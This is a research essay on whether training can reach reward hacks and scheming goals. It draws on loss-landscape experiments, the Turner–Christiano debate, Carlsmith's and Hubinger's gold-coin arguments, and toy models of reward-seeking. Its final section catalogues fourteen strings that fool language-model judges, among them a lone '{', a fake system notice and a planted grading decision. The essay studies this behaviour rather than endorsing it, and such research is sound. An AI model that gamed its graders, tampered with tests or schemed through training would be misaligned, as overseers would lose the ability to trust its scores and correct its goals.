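| Lubana and colleagues' method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| From random weights | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network could recognize objects about as well as it could after the new method, but it still classified images by the box whenever there was one. The new method added two terms to the loss. One raised the loss along the straight line back to the old weights, and the other made the network represent images of the same kind of object similarly with and without boxes. Both terms used images with boxes. Without the first term, accuracy on images with correct boxes stayed at 93%, which suggests that the network still relied on the boxes.

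Lubana and colleagues describe ordinary fine-tuning as having to overcome a loss barrier. A lack of signal seems at least as good an explanation, because the 2,500 images contained no boxes, so a network's response to a box barely affected its loss on them. Once the objective included images with boxes, gradient descent changed that response within 20 passes through the data. The curved paths are also evidence against a barrier that every route must cross.

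The box resembles an exploit that a model has already learned, and the experiment suggests that later training may leave such an exploit intact if that training never tests for it. The experiment doesn't show whether training can cross a barrier to reach a better-scoring exploit, because the box would do little to improve the score of a network that already labels the images correctly.

### How noise and large steps cross a barrier

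The noise in SGD can carry a network over a small barrier, much as a large step can. A model with one weight $w$ and two training examples is enough to explain how. The losses on the two examples are

$$\ell_1 = -e^{-(w-2)^2}, \qquad \ell_2 = -e^{-(w-2)^2} - e^{-100(w-1)^2}.$$

The losses on both examples have a wide valley around $w = 2$, and the loss on the second also has a narrow pit near $w = 1$. SGD picks one of the two examples at random for each step. When the weight is in the pit, every step on the first example moves it toward 2. At a learning rate of 0.05, five such steps in a row are enough to leave the pit. The table compares this with a deeper pit and a wider one.

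| Pit in the second example | Steps in a row needed | Chance of such a run within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5 | 81% |
| Twice as deep | 6 | 55% |
| Twice as wide | 9 | 9% |

The pit's width matters more than its depth because the steps that move the weight out come from an example without the pit. Greater depth only moves the pit's edge slightly farther out. Escape is usually even faster than the table suggests, since a step on the second example can overshoot the narrow pit.

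When the pit is twice as deep, its average loss is about $-1.37$, compared with $-1$ in the wide valley. Noise can therefore move the weight away from the best solution. Similarly, an exploit that works only at very precise weight settings might be lost during further training even if a model reached it.

Smaller steps make escape much harder. At a learning rate of 0.01, escape takes about 25 steps in a row on the first example, and the chance that any given 25 steps all use that example is about one in 33 million. Depth also matters far more if the noise has the same strength everywhere and the steps are small, because the typical waiting time then grows exponentially with the height of the barrier. In a large network, noise also spreads over a huge number of directions, few of which may lead out. Noise is therefore a plausible way across small barriers, but not a generally reliable way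 across large ones.

### Barriers and plateaus in language models

Before 2025, most experiments on connectivity used image classifiers. Language models have symmetries beyond the reordering of neurons. For example, rotating a model's internal coordinates and adjusting all the connected weights leaves its output unchanged. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) accounted for more of these symmetries and found straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, which are small, early language models.

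Zhang and colleagues repeated this with GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights on five text datasets. After alignment, the straight-line barriers were still 0.18 to 0.45. Adding one bend to the path reduced them to between 0.01 and 0.06. They also joined a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon. In the two-neuron network, a barrier had separated the solutions from these two optimizers. Here, the loss at the points they reported along the path was between 3.48 and 3.55.

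Li and Shen (2026) studied larger models in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. Between two independently trained versions of Pythia-1B, with about a billion weights each, the straight-line barrier was 4.60 before alignment. In the usual units, this means that the model typically gives the correct next piece of text about a hundredth as much probability at the worst point on the line as at the endpoints. After Li and Shen trained the alignment to lower the loss on the line, the barrier was 0.23, which reduces that probability by about a fifth. The barrier was also low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but clearly higher for OLMo-7B, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Li and Shen tested only straight lines, and a bent path might have had a lower barrier.

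Language models can also have plateaus when a grader marks each answer as right or wrong. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved models' weights in random directions and measured the models' scores on tests of mathematics, coding, safety and general knowledge. The scores stayed the same over some distance and then collapsed. The flat regions were wider in larger models. A short move in the worst direction, which the researchers found by optimization, destroyed the model's abilities.

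The flat regions appeared mainly when the researchers scored complete answers as right or wrong. The landscape was smooth when they measured the probabilities a model gave to answers. Reinforcement learning samples answers according to those probabilities, so the average reward can have a slope even where the score of the model's most likely answer doesn't change.

Improvements may also be easy to find near a trained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to all the weights of language models and tested whether they did better on a task. Among models with half a billion to 32 billion weights, the share of changes that helped grew with model size. Helpful changes were extremely rare near untrained networks. Gan and Isola then generated up to 5,000 altered models, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard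 training methods, including GRPO, although part of the gain came from better answer formatting.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains without changing the model's weights. They instead gave each voter a fixed random preference for some words over others. On a set of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for voters with altered weights. Varied answers, selection and voting may therefore explain most of the effect.

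*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) scored altered models individually instead of combining their answers by vote. From 300 random changes of several sizes, the researchers kept the 20 that did best on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. For 12 of 18 models, at least one of the 20 altered versions still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of them did. Good solutions may therefore lie close to some trained models, but these experiments are weak evidence that such solutions surround large models in general.

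There is stronger evidence that plateaus and slow directions obstruct gradient descent than that barriers do. The proven barriers and bad minima are mostly in small networks. In large networks, the measured barriers lie on straight paths, and where researchers tried adding one bend to the path, nearly all of the rise in loss disappeared. Plateaus, by contrast, appear in the loss during ordinary training, as in the parity and induction-circuit experiments.

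However, the experiments connected only networks that training had already reached, and none involved an exploit that lowers the reward until it is complete. A grader could create such a barrier, for instance by penalizing clumsy attempts to edit the tests more than honest failures. Training would then need a large step, noise or an occasional complete success to get past it.

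## Goals that would raise reward only once complete

A motive can also count as an exploit if it leads a model to game its graders. A model that wanted a high reward for its own sake would look for weaknesses in any grader it understood. A schemer, which performs well in training to gain power later, would do the same if that helped it get through training. Either motive could raise the reward on many tasks at once, but it is hard to say what a partly formed version of such a motive would be, or why it would raise the reward at all.

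### Can training strengthen a thought that never occurs?

In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that reinforcement learning inherently produces AIs that pursue reward. In one of Turner's examples, a person trains an AI to put trash in a can by pressing a button each time it succeeds. At those moments the AI's network is computing where the trash is and how to grab it, so the updates strengthen those computations. The AI may later learn that the button triggers the updates. But training has never strengthened a computation aimed at pressing the button, so on Turner's view this knowledge alone gives the AI no reason to press it, just as training in a room with blue walls wouldn't be expected to make the AI care about blue walls.

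The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that similar reasoning would rule out things that training evidently does. It would imply, for example, that a language model starting with only statistical associations between words could never learn to use their meanings, yet Christiano took it for granted that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had done so. He argued that once a model understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded should earn more reward than simply trying to do the task. He therefore expected gradient descent to favor choosing actions this way over time, though he granted that this was not a theorem.

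Turner answered that the comparison was imperfect because reinforcement learning only updates a model on what it tried. Training on text supplies an exact gradient toward the correct next word, even if the model would hardly ever have produced that word.

This reply concerns exploration, meaning whether the model ever produces the behavior that would earn more reward. Turner gave the example of an agent that has always earned a reward of 1 for raspberries and now faces a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If the agent never enters the maze, no update moves it toward blueberries. An agent that understood its own training might even stay out on purpose, because eating the blueberry would change what it wants. Another participant objected that an agent able to predict this update could also predict the reward, and would go get it. But that objection largely assumes that the agent already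 chooses by predicted reward, which was the point in dispute.

Christiano doubted that exploration was the main issue. Graders are imperfect, so they score some of a model's ordinary attempts too high and others too low. Those attempts therefore already contain information about the difference between scoring well and doing the task well. The remaining question is whether optimization can use that information through small changes to the weights.

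A short calculation suggests when they can. Suppose the network already computes an estimate $g(y)$ of how much the grader will like an answer $y$, but ignores it when choosing what to answer. Let a weight $w$, initially zero, connect the estimate to the choice, so that the probability of each answer becomes proportional to $\pi(y)\,e^{w g(y)}$. The slope of the average reward $J$ at the start is then

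$$\left.\frac{dJ}{dw}\right|_{w=0} = \operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(g(y),\,R(y)\big),$$

the covariance between the estimate and the actual reward over the answers the model already gives. For example, a model might find two answers equally likely, one of which earns 1 and the other 0. Let $g$ be $+1$ for the answer the model expects the grader to prefer and $-1$ for the other. If the estimate is right on every task, the slope is 0.5. If it is right on three tasks out of four, the slope is 0.25, and at chance level it is zero.

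So a model that predicts its grader even slightly better than chance can raise its reward gradually by learning to use that prediction, without sampling any new kind of answer. A model that can't predict its grader would have to learn both to predict it and to use the prediction when choosing answers. Neither change raises reward without the other, so the gradient starts at or near zero, as in the toy reward $ab$. Whether gradient descent finds the exploit therefore depends largely on whether something else has already taught the model to predict its grader.

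Language models probably learn what reward is from training on text, before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward. For this reason, Turner (2025), in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, withdrew one of the original arguments, which was that reward would have to become a system's main goal early in reinforcement learning, before the system knew what reward was. Turner had been thinking mostly of agents that learn from scratch.

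Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer in the strong sense of one that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. On this view, what people call reward hacking is mostly the discovery of unintended solutions. A reader commenting on the same post suggested that recent models fall somewhere in between, since their goal seems to be to "solve the task" in a sense that can include tampering with the test code.

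The calculation shows how a prediction of the grader's response could come to influence a model's answers. It doesn't settle this disagreement, because a model could use such a prediction on some tasks without caring about reward anywhere else.

### The gold-coin example

Scheming is a harder case because the motive concerns things that training doesn't measure. Carlsmith calls the period whose consequences affect the updates an "episode". If a model gets an hour to solve a problem and its score depends only on that hour, the episode is an hour long. A schemer's goal lies beyond the episode. Carlsmith asks whether SGD could "notice" that giving a model such a goal would improve its score, meaning whether the gradient points toward that change.

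Hubinger's *Sticky goals* (2022) describes how training might give a model a long-term goal. In Hubinger's example, a model has learned to want gold coins during the current episode, a goal that roughly matches what training rewards but doesn't earn the highest possible score. The model then learns enough about the training process that it would score better if it used this knowledge to aim directly at what training rewards. Gradient descent removes the time limit from the model's goal, so that it wants coins over all time. The model now has a reason to use its knowledge, since a good score protects its goal from further changes.

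In words this is a small edit. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, objects that the edit may have no rewarded intermediate stages. Suppose that an episode lasts an hour and that the model could not act freely, safe from further training, for at least a year. The time limit might then lengthen as follows:

| What the model wants | What it has reason to do in training | Reward compared with the start |
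|---|---|---|
| Coins this hour | Collect coins now | Same |
| Coins over the next two hours | Give up coins now if that brings more in the second hour | Same or lower |
| Coins over the next month | Give up coins now for more later; playing along all month would gain it nothing | Same or lower |
| Coins over all time | Score as well as possible until it can act freely | Higher |

Whether the middle rows form a barrier or a plateau depends on the tasks. If episodes often let the model trade coins now for coins later, a somewhat longer horizon lowers the reward, and training shortens the horizon again. If episodes never offer that trade, a longer horizon doesn't change the reward, so the gradient neither lengthens nor shortens it.

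The change could also be divided into steps by having the model act on the unlimited goal more and more often, rather than by lengthening its horizon. Suppose acting on the original goal earns an average reward of 0.9 and scheming earns 1. A model that schemes in a share $\lambda$ of its attempts then earns $0.9 + 0.1\lambda$, so every increase in $\lambda$ raises the average reward. Similarly, a policy that exploits a grader in 1% of attempts can improve by doing so in 2%. But this path starts from a model that already has the unlimited goal some of the time, along with the reasoning that turns this goal into good scores.

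That reasoning may be a large part of what gradient descent would have to build. Some accounts of scheming treat a model as having a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that pursues whatever the slot contains. If models were built like that, removing the time limit from the goal would redirect the whole engine at once. Carlsmith doubts that human minds work this way and gives the example of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. No tiny change to the strengths of his synapses would turn him into a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to the distant future. His habits, attention and plans would have to change along with his goal.

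The example is weaker evidence about a long series of changes. Training makes many small updates, and a single one rarely changes a network much. The example doesn't show whether each update in some series would raise the reward, which is the question here. Carlsmith also observes that people who become longtermists often seem to start from ordinary values, such as being kind to those around them, and extend them.

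### Why Carlsmith does not rule the change out

Carlsmith distrusts the intuition that a space with so many dimensions contains no improving path, and the gradual evolution of the eye is a reason for that caution. Experiments on large networks found little evidence of barriers but many plateaus, so they only partly support this caution.

Training could also arrive at many different schemer-like goals, because a model could scheme for the sake of gold coins, solved math problems or almost anything else it wanted in large enough amounts. Carlsmith compares this to looking for the nearest restaurant in an area with ten Mexican and a hundred Chinese restaurants. The nearest is probably Chinese, even if no particular Chinese restaurant is especially close. If each of 100 schemer-like goals had an independent 1% chance of being reachable by a gradually improving path, the chance that at least one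 was reachable would be about 63%.

The chances probably aren't independent, though. Carlsmith adds that the comparison works less well if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same neighborhood. A model that starts with a goal limited to the episode must extend its time horizon beyond the episode to reach any schemer-like goal, so anything that prevents that extension keeps it from reaching any of them.

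Goals that don't lead to scheming may be easier to reach. From the beginning, training has pushed the model toward what earns reward, so its goal is probably already close to one that earns full reward without scheming. If a model has learned to collect round gold things when only coins count, learning to ignore the other round gold things may be a smaller change than learning to plan for the distant future. The difference is larger if the model has no separate component that holds its goal and instead consists of many overlapping habits, all shaped by what earns reward within an episode.

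So the objection about small steps is strongest against the idea that gradient descent would create a long-term goal because scheming raises reward, though Carlsmith would not rely on the objection for safety.

### A goal that arises first and pays later

The objection is much weaker if the model already has the goal. Before a model understands how developers are training it, wanting gold coins over all time may earn as much reward as wanting them during the episode, because the model doesn't know that other episodes exist or has few chances to trade coins now for coins later. Training doesn't favor the unlimited goal over the limited one, but it doesn't remove the unlimited goal either. Later the model learns about the training process and works out that a high score would help protect its goal. The goal then raises the reward, so training strengthens it.

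Like the flat stone in the bridge, the goal stays the same but becomes useful later, raising reward only once the model has learned more about the world. That learning has its own gradually improving path, because knowing more about the world improves performance on many tasks.

The goal need not control the whole model at first. Carlsmith describes a version in which a long-term curiosity drive arises among many other drives and sometimes leads the model to reason like a schemer. Once this reasoning works, SGD can gradually increase the share of the network used for it, because each increase raises the reward a little. This is the gradual increase in $\lambda$ from the coin example, but here something other than the reward for scheming provides the missing starting point.

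Whether such goals would arise is uncertain, and Carlsmith considers this one of the weaker parts of the usual argument for expecting schemers. One reason to expect them is that many natural goals have no time limit. A model that has learned to solve a math problem may still care whether the problem gets solved after its five-minute episode ends. A model may also measure time in other units, such as simulation steps or words of text, which may not match the calendar time that defines an episode.

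On the other hand, training doesn't directly reward a model for caring about what happens after the episode, and penalizes it whenever that concern distracts from the task. A model given five minutes to solve a problem would get a low score if it spent them writing an appeal for someone to solve it within the next century. Developers can also create such conflicts deliberately, for example by offering a model fewer coins now in return for more later and training it to refuse.

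This test works best before the model understands its situation, since a schemer might refuse the trade to look harmless. Carlsmith lists several reasons developers might miss that opportunity. They may not think of every long-term goal that fits the training tasks, and they may not know when the model comes to understand its situation. A model trained on enough text may be close to understanding it before reinforcement learning begins. A long-term goal could also form later, for instance when a model with many vague and conflicting drives reflects on what it wants.

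How a goal arises affects which goals to worry about. If it arises by chance, scheming is likely only if goals that lead to scheming are common. If gradient descent could search for a goal that raises the reward, it might find one even if such goals were rare. But it might equally find one that has nothing to do with power. Carlsmith's example is a model that wants its developers to get raises and performs well because it expects that to help them.

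### Selection among motives that behave alike

In 2025, AI safety researchers proposed the behavioral selection model, a more general way to think about how motives gain strength. It treats a trained AI model as a collection of cognitive patterns, or computations that influence what the AI does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen it. For example, a pattern that makes an agent grab trash when it sees some will gain influence if grabbing trash earns reward.

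Three kinds of motive can do equally well under this kind of selection. A model might want reward for its own sake (a reward-seeker), want it only as a means to something else (a schemer), or have a collection of narrower drives, such as pleasing the user in conversations and passing the visible tests in programming tasks, that together earn full reward on every training task. All three can produce the same behavior in training and differ only afterward, so the reward doesn't favor any of them.

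The model's initial state must then help decide between these motives, along with anything else that makes one easier to learn. A single general goal may take fewer weights to represent than a long list of special cases, but narrow habits are faster because they skip the reasoning about how to get reward. The framework treats such influences somewhat like prior probabilities, which the evidence from training then revises.

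The framework doesn't assume that training finds the best-rewarded behavior. Its proposers note that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without certain reward hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them. They add that a model caught and penalized a few times early in training for a crude exploit may stop trying anything similar, and so never discover a subtle version that would have gone unpunished. They concede that the framework predicts little if accidents like this usually decide the outcome of training.

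General motives have an advantage when training includes many kinds of task. A patchwork of task-specific drives has none suited to a new kind of task. If the model can still work out what the grader rewards, an attempt guided by that reasoning may succeed. The update then strengthens a pattern that also applies to other tasks, whereas a habit that works on only one kind of task gets strengthened only there.

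### A toy model of reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* (2026) expresses this reasoning in equations. It defines a reward-seeker as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward across many training environments (types of task, each with its own grader) and acts on that reasoning. A model doesn't need to seek reward to score highly, since it could in principle memorize a good action for every situation in training. But the post reports that reward-seeking reasoning has already emerged, and it analyzes when to expect it.

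The toy model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds. With probability $p$ the model reasons about reward, and its average reward is then $s$. Otherwise it relies on habits that suit the particular environment, and its average reward is $l$. Its overall average is

$$J = p\,s + (1-p)\,l.$$

The difference $s-l$ is the skill gap. Each of the three quantities lies between 0 and 1, and a sigmoid function of a single adjustable number determines it. With $\theta_p$, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_l$ for those numbers, following the gradient of $J$ in one environment gives

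$$\frac{d\theta_p}{dt} = p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \frac{d\theta_s}{dt} = \alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{d\theta_l}{dt} = \alpha_l\,(1-p)\,l(1-l).$$

The learnabilities $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_l$ set how fast each skill improves with practice, compared with how fast the propensity $p$ changes. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more reward than the local habits. The other two equations contain the factors $p$ and $1-p$ because a skill improves only in the attempts that use it.

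If reward-seeking is rare, the local habits therefore get nearly all the practice. They may close the skill gap before reward-seeking has spread, and after that training no longer pushes the model toward reward-seeking. The probability $p$ itself grows at a rate of $p^2(1-p)^2(s-l)$, so at the same skill gap a behavior that starts at 1% initially grows about 100 times as fast as one that starts at 0.1%. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics" in reinforcement learning.

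Training in more environments can change the outcome. If reward-seeking transfers perfectly, an attempt that succeeds in one environment makes reward-seeking more likely in all of them, so $N$ similar environments reinforce it $N$ times as much as one would. If the local habits don't transfer at all, each still improves only through practice in its own environment.

A simplified version shows how much variety this takes. Suppose the local habits start with an average reward of 0.2 and have a learnability of 1, while reward-seeking earns 0.8 throughout. Dividing the rate of change of $p$ by that of $l$ removes time from the equations:

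$$\frac{dp}{p^2(1-p)} = N\,\frac{(0.8-l)}{l^2(1-l)^2}\,dl.$$

The skill gap closes at $l=0.8$, and integrating the right-hand side from $l=0.2$ to that point gives about $3.9N$. Integrating the left-hand side from a small starting value $p_0$ to one half gives roughly $1/p_0$. Reward-seeking therefore makes up at least half of all attempts before the habits catch up if $N$ is at least about $0.26/p_0$.

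| Share of attempts that are reward-seeking at the start | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 26 |
| 0.1% | 260 |
| 0.01% | 2,600 |

If the share starts at 0.1%, then by the time the habits catch up it has risen only to 0.1004% with a single environment, but it passes 50% with 260. In the full model, the skill of reward-seeking would then improve too, because the model would practice it often and practice the habits less and less. This would help reward-seeking keep its lead.

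In this version, a behavior that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. On a log-log graph, the boundary between the two outcomes is a straight line. *Physics of RL* also found a nearly straight boundary, which stayed similar in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in starting skill, learning speed and how much they had in common.

### Which assumptions drive the result

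The difference in transfer matters most. Suppose reward-seeking still transfers perfectly, but each improvement in a local habit brings 1% of the same improvement to every other environment. The advantage from variety is then no longer $N$ but

$$\frac{N}{1 + 0.01\,(N-1)},$$

which never exceeds 100. A start of 0.1% requires an advantage of about 260, so no number of environments would be enough. Reward-seeking would have to start at about 0.26% or more.

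Ordinary skills often do transfer. A reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic, which is not reward-seeking, probably generalizes well across tasks. The author replied that most of the abstract reasoning developers hope for may be similar. If so, more varied training would also strengthen general honest skills, and it isn't obvious whether they or reward-seeking would dominate.

The result also requires reward-seeking to earn more than the local habits at the start. If it earns less, it becomes rarer under the first equation, and adding environments speeds up its decline. Another reader suggested that reward-seeking might borrow all its competence from the local skills. It would then add reasoning without improving performance, and any penalty for that reasoning would put it at a disadvantage. But according to the post, borrowing could help if reward-seeking has an advantage of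 its own, because its reward would rise along with the local skills, making it harder for the habits to catch up.

The toy model simplifies in other ways. Real attempts don't divide neatly into reward-seeking and everything else, a single number can't capture every way of thinking about reward, and the effects of different environments may not be additive. The post acknowledges these limits and says not to take the details too seriously.

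For the question of gradual paths, the most important assumption is that $p$ starts above zero. The model describes how a motive that already works some of the time can spread, but it has no equation for how the first reward-seeking attempt comes about. If $p$ is exactly zero, it stays at zero however varied the training is, so the starting rate is the first thing to measure. Researchers have measured such rates for simpler exploits, but a motive is harder to identify than a behavior. As Turner notes, a model that writes about wanting a higher reward may only be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well.

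The scaling law itself has not yet been tested. *Physics of RL* considers it hopeless to check the assumptions one by one in existing training runs. It instead proposes small experiments with language models in which researchers can measure, and perhaps set, the skill gap, the learnabilities and the transfer between environments. If the equations predict the results, researchers could try to measure the same quantities in the training of the most capable models.

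## Fourteen loopholes in language-model judges

An exploit's starting rate is easiest to measure when the exploit is a short string of text. Such exploits exist because developers often use one language model to grade another's answers when no simple rule can check them. The judge model compares each answer with a reference answer and replies yes or no, and the reply becomes the reward. A judge that grades ordinary answers accurately may still accept nonsense.

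Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. Their seven-billion-weight model had stopped answering questions, and 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought process:". The judge, a model ten times as large, accepted about 90% of the smaller model's outputs.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model of the same size was trained against a judge that the researchers had fine-tuned to grade more accurately. The model learned to answer with a lone "{" or long stretches of gibberish. After about 450 training iterations its reward rose sharply, but its scores from an independent grader showed no similar improvement. A model trained against the original judge never exploited it, although that judge also accepted many nonsense answers when the researchers tested it directly. Knowing a judge's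 flaws is therefore not enough to predict which ones training will find.

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict this before training. They used 14 patterns, 13 from Huang and colleagues and one from Zhao and colleagues, which fall into roughly four kinds:

| Kind | Patterns |
|---|---|
| No content | a lone symbol such as "{"; random characters; an opener such as "Thought process:" |
| A bare verdict | "True"; a verdict repeated five times; a verdict in look-alike letters, in LaTeX or in HTML |
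| A message to the grader | a fake system notice; a fake debugging command; a planted grading decision |
| A claim to be right | an appeal to the model's own advanced methods; a mention of a proof that never follows; a claim in another language |

Each of these exploits takes a single step. A model that writes "{" has carried out the whole exploit, so the only partial version is using it occasionally.

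### What a reward is worth in a group

The study trained its models with GRPO, which scores each answer against other answers to the same problem. If $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\bar r$ the group's average and $s$ its standard deviation, the answer's advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}.$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$.

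| Accepted answers out of eight | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 1.62 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −0.94 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −1.62 |
| 7 | 0.35 | −2.47 |

The same reward therefore counts seven times as much when only one of the eight answers in a group receives it as when seven do. The RLHF Book notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. When the model nearly always gets a question wrong, an accepted "{" may be the only answer in its group to receive a reward.

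### Planting the patterns at three doses

Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They classed problems as hard if the model solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved them five to seven times. Each run had 300 steps, and at each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and a separate rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct.

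The seven judges had between 0.5 billion and 35 billion weights. They included both versions of the judge from Huang and colleagues' experiment and xVerify, which accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The researchers set aside three judges to test whether their findings carried over. On the model's ordinary answers, the six judges they measured were 93% to 99% accurate, averaged over right and wrong answers.

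The model almost never produced any of the patterns by itself, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples (6, 24 or 80). They made three starting models, and each pattern appeared at a different one of these rates in each model. This let them vary how often the model produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

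They then estimated each pattern's propensity $\hat p$ from 4,000 answers by the starting model, and the judge's acceptance rate $a$ by submitting the pattern as the answer to 471 problems. Multiplied by the number of answers per step, these give the exposure,

$$E = 256 \times \hat p \times a,$$

which is the number of rewarded uses of the pattern to expect per step at the start of training. A pattern that makes up 2.13% of answers and fools the judge 61% of the time has an exposure of 3.3.

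### Which pattern the model exploited first

Every ten steps, the researchers collected 200 answers to problems outside the training set. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrong but accepted answers with that pattern had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks, and they dated the onset to the first of the two. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the one the model produced most often came first in only 2. In 5 runs, the first pattern exploited was neither the most accepted nor the most produced.

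These 12 runs share three starting models, so they are not independent tests. A stronger test used six new starting models, each with only two planted patterns that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The researchers chose the pairs so that exposure predicted one winner and either acceptance or propensity predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The pattern predicted by exposure won all six times. The table shows one run for each pair.

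| Pattern | Share of answers at the start | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to advanced methods | 2.1% | 61% | 3.33 | step 60 |
| Missing proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.35 | none |
| | | | | |
| "{" | 2.5% | 69% | 4.33 | step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.46 | step 50 |
| | | | | |
| Missing proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.23 | step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.43 | none |

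Acceptance alone still helps predict which patterns a model will exploit at all. In the 24 runs with the four main judges, ranking patterns by acceptance placed an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 93.7% of the time, compared with 97.4% for exposure.

Exposure also explains the puzzle from Huang and colleagues' experiment. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate than the original on ordinary answers, but on hard problems, models exploited it in all three runs and the original in one of three. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the original on 13%, so models that started out identical had higher exposures under the fine-tuned judge.

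In each of four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern with a rule, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. The model found another pattern each time. Blocking the pattern that had originally dominated delayed the onset of exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps.

Onset came sooner at higher exposure, roughly in proportion to $1/E$. The researchers' fitted formula is equivalent to

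$$t \approx \frac{281}{E^{1.03}},$$

which gives step 82 for an exposure of 3.3 and step 26 for an exposure of 10. A simple growth model predicts the same pattern. Suppose the probability $p$ of a rare exploit grows in proportion to $p^2$, as in the toy model of reward-seeking, at a rate $c\,a\,p^2$ with a constant $c$. Starting from $p_0$, the time for the probability to grow by a factor $g$ is then

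$$t = \frac{1 - 1/g}{c\,a\,p_0},$$

which is inversely proportional to the exposure. The relationship may be looser elsewhere, since Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found that a higher starting rate of cheating on coding tasks doesn't always lead to an earlier onset.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

None of the 12 runs on easy problems led to exploitation, even though some patterns had exposures as high as 9.4. Early in training, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

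The average effect of an exploit also depends on how often the judge rejects it. A pattern with acceptance rate $a$, in groups where the judge accepts a share $q$ of answers, has an expected advantage of roughly

$$a\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} - (1-a)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} = \frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

For a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time, this is about 0.98 if the judge accepts 21% of all answers, and about −0.06 if it accepts 64%. On easy problems, training would slightly discourage this exploit, because the model's honest attempts succeed more often. Training therefore reinforces an exploit only if it does better than the model's usual answers, which is harder when the model is good at the task.

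This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. Exposure predicted that the fake system notice would win, but a different pattern did. The judge accepted the notice 30% of the time, which gave it almost no advantage because the judge already accepted 26% of the starting model's answers.

The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, which could account for some of the difference. Early in training, the judges accepted 14.7% of the planted patterns in both sets, so the difference wasn't due to the judges being more lenient on hard problems.

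The same formula shows why another loophole sometimes took over later. Once an exploit makes up most of the answers in each group, $q$ approaches the exploit's acceptance rate, and the exploit's advantage falls toward zero. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still gain. In the run where "{" won at step 40, the judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, and "Thought process:" had replaced "{" by step 300.

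A better exploit can also become unreachable if the model stops producing it. In the first run in the table, the judge accepted the missing proof 90% of the time and the appeal to advanced methods 61% of the time. But the missing proof disappeared from the model's answers before it could become the main exploit, so training could not reinforce it and the model kept appealing to advanced methods.

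### How long the wait would be without planting

Before any planting, the researchers had collected 174,760 answers from the model, and only 19 matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge accepted every match, a training step of 256 answers would contain 0.028 rewarded exploits on average, or about one every 36 steps.

Each pattern that took hold in the main runs had between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by its onset. At 0.028 per step, reaching that many would take roughly 8,000 to 29,000 steps. This rough estimate is not a result from Lyu and colleagues, and it assumes that the exploit doesn't become more common along the way. Growth would shorten the wait. But the wait could also be longer, because the 19 answers may have been spread over several patterns, and no judge accepts all of them every time. The fitted formula, which reflects the growth seen in the main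 runs, gives about 11,000 steps for an exposure of 0.028, though that exposure is far outside the range of the data.

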